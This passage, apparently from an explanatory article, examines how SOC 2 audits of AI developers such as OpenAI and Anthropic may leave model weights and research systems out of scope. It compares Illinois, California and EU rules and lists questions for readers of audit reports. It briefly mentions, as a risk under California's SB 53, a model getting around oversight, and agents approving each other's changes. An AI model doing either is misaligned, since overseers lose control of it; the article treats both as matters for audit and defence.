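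The AICPA responded partly through peer review, in which accountants periodically inspect one another's firms. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, published in Journal of Accountancy in May 2026, describes a plan for AICPA staff to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work, starting on 1 June. The staff would contact the lead reviewers early and help them choose which engagements to inspect. A firm that did poorly might have to revise its quality management or let an outside party review its finished engagements. In the Journal of Accountancy podcast *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, the AICPA also discussed the ethical risks of working with these vendors and explained why a SOC 2 report is not a certification.

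Fast, cheap reports rely on standard text. A vendor's template, written for ordinary software companies, could leave model weights out of a system description without anyone deciding to exclude them.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI's or Anthropic's recent auditors work this way. A customer with the full report can check, because a careful auditor's tests refer to the company's actual systems. "Inspected the approval records for 25 requests to the weights store" is evidence of real work, while "inspected the access policy" could appear in any company's report. Peer review helps with the quality of such tests but not with the audit's scope, since a reviewer could find an examination of the API excellent and have no reason to ask why the company left research out.

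### Laws that start with the developer

Some lawmakers place duties on the company that develops a powerful model, whatever products it sells, so the boundary doesn't depend on what an API needs.

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. It goes further than SOC 2 in one respect, because a developer can't avoid the audit by choosing a narrow product as its subject. How much the audit would reveal about weights or internal use depends on the standard the auditor applies. If that standard is the developer's own safety framework, vague promises will make the audit easy to pass, as vague service commitments do under SOC 2.

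California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more specific about the subject but doesn't require an outside audit. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by anyone inside or outside the company. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

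The California duty on weights complements a typical SOC 2 report, because unreleased weights are the least likely to be inside an audited API. But California relies on the developer's own account and on penalties for false or misleading statements, so nobody has to check a sample of access records on the training cluster.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for those models and their physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice describes specific measures, including protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders, and treats outside security reviews as one way to check that the measures work. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Act does not require a yearly report from an independent auditor. A SOC 2 examination could supply some evidence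 of compliance, but only for the systems it covered.

A developer could use one set of tests for several of these purposes. An auditor who samples access to research storage for an Illinois audit will probably have collected most of the evidence needed for a SOC 2 report on the research environment. That would weaken the cost objection considerably from 2028, because the company would already have to prepare for an annual audit, and a second opinion on the same evidence should add only a modest expense.

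### Questions for a reader with access

A customer who obtains either company's full SOC 2 report can answer many of the questions that public documents leave open.

1. Which products, dates and categories does the auditor's opinion cover, and which firm signed it?
2. Does management include model weights in its description of data or software, and does it designate them as confidential?
3. Which commitment or system requirement would the company break if someone copied the weights and touched nothing else?
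4. Do the listed systems include fine-tuning machines, research storage or training clusters? Are any of these named as exclusions?
5. Which controls answer CC6.7, and would any of them detect a very large file that leaves slowly over several weeks?
6. How did the auditor test the connection between research and production under CC6.6? Do the two share a login directory, a store of passwords and keys, or a package service?
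7. Do researchers appear among the people in the system, and how many employees can reach the production copy of the weights?
8. How does the company identify agents with production access? Under CC8.1, can an agent approve a change that another agent wrote?
9. Which suppliers has management carved out? Are Mixpanel, for OpenAI, or Irregular, for Anthropic, anywhere in the report?
10. Did the auditor draw samples of leavers, security alerts and incidents from the whole company or only from the product teams?
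11. Which tests found exceptions, and did management explain what caused them?
12. When did the auditor sign, and did management disclose any later events? For OpenAI's latest report, did the signature come before or after the company learned of the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents?
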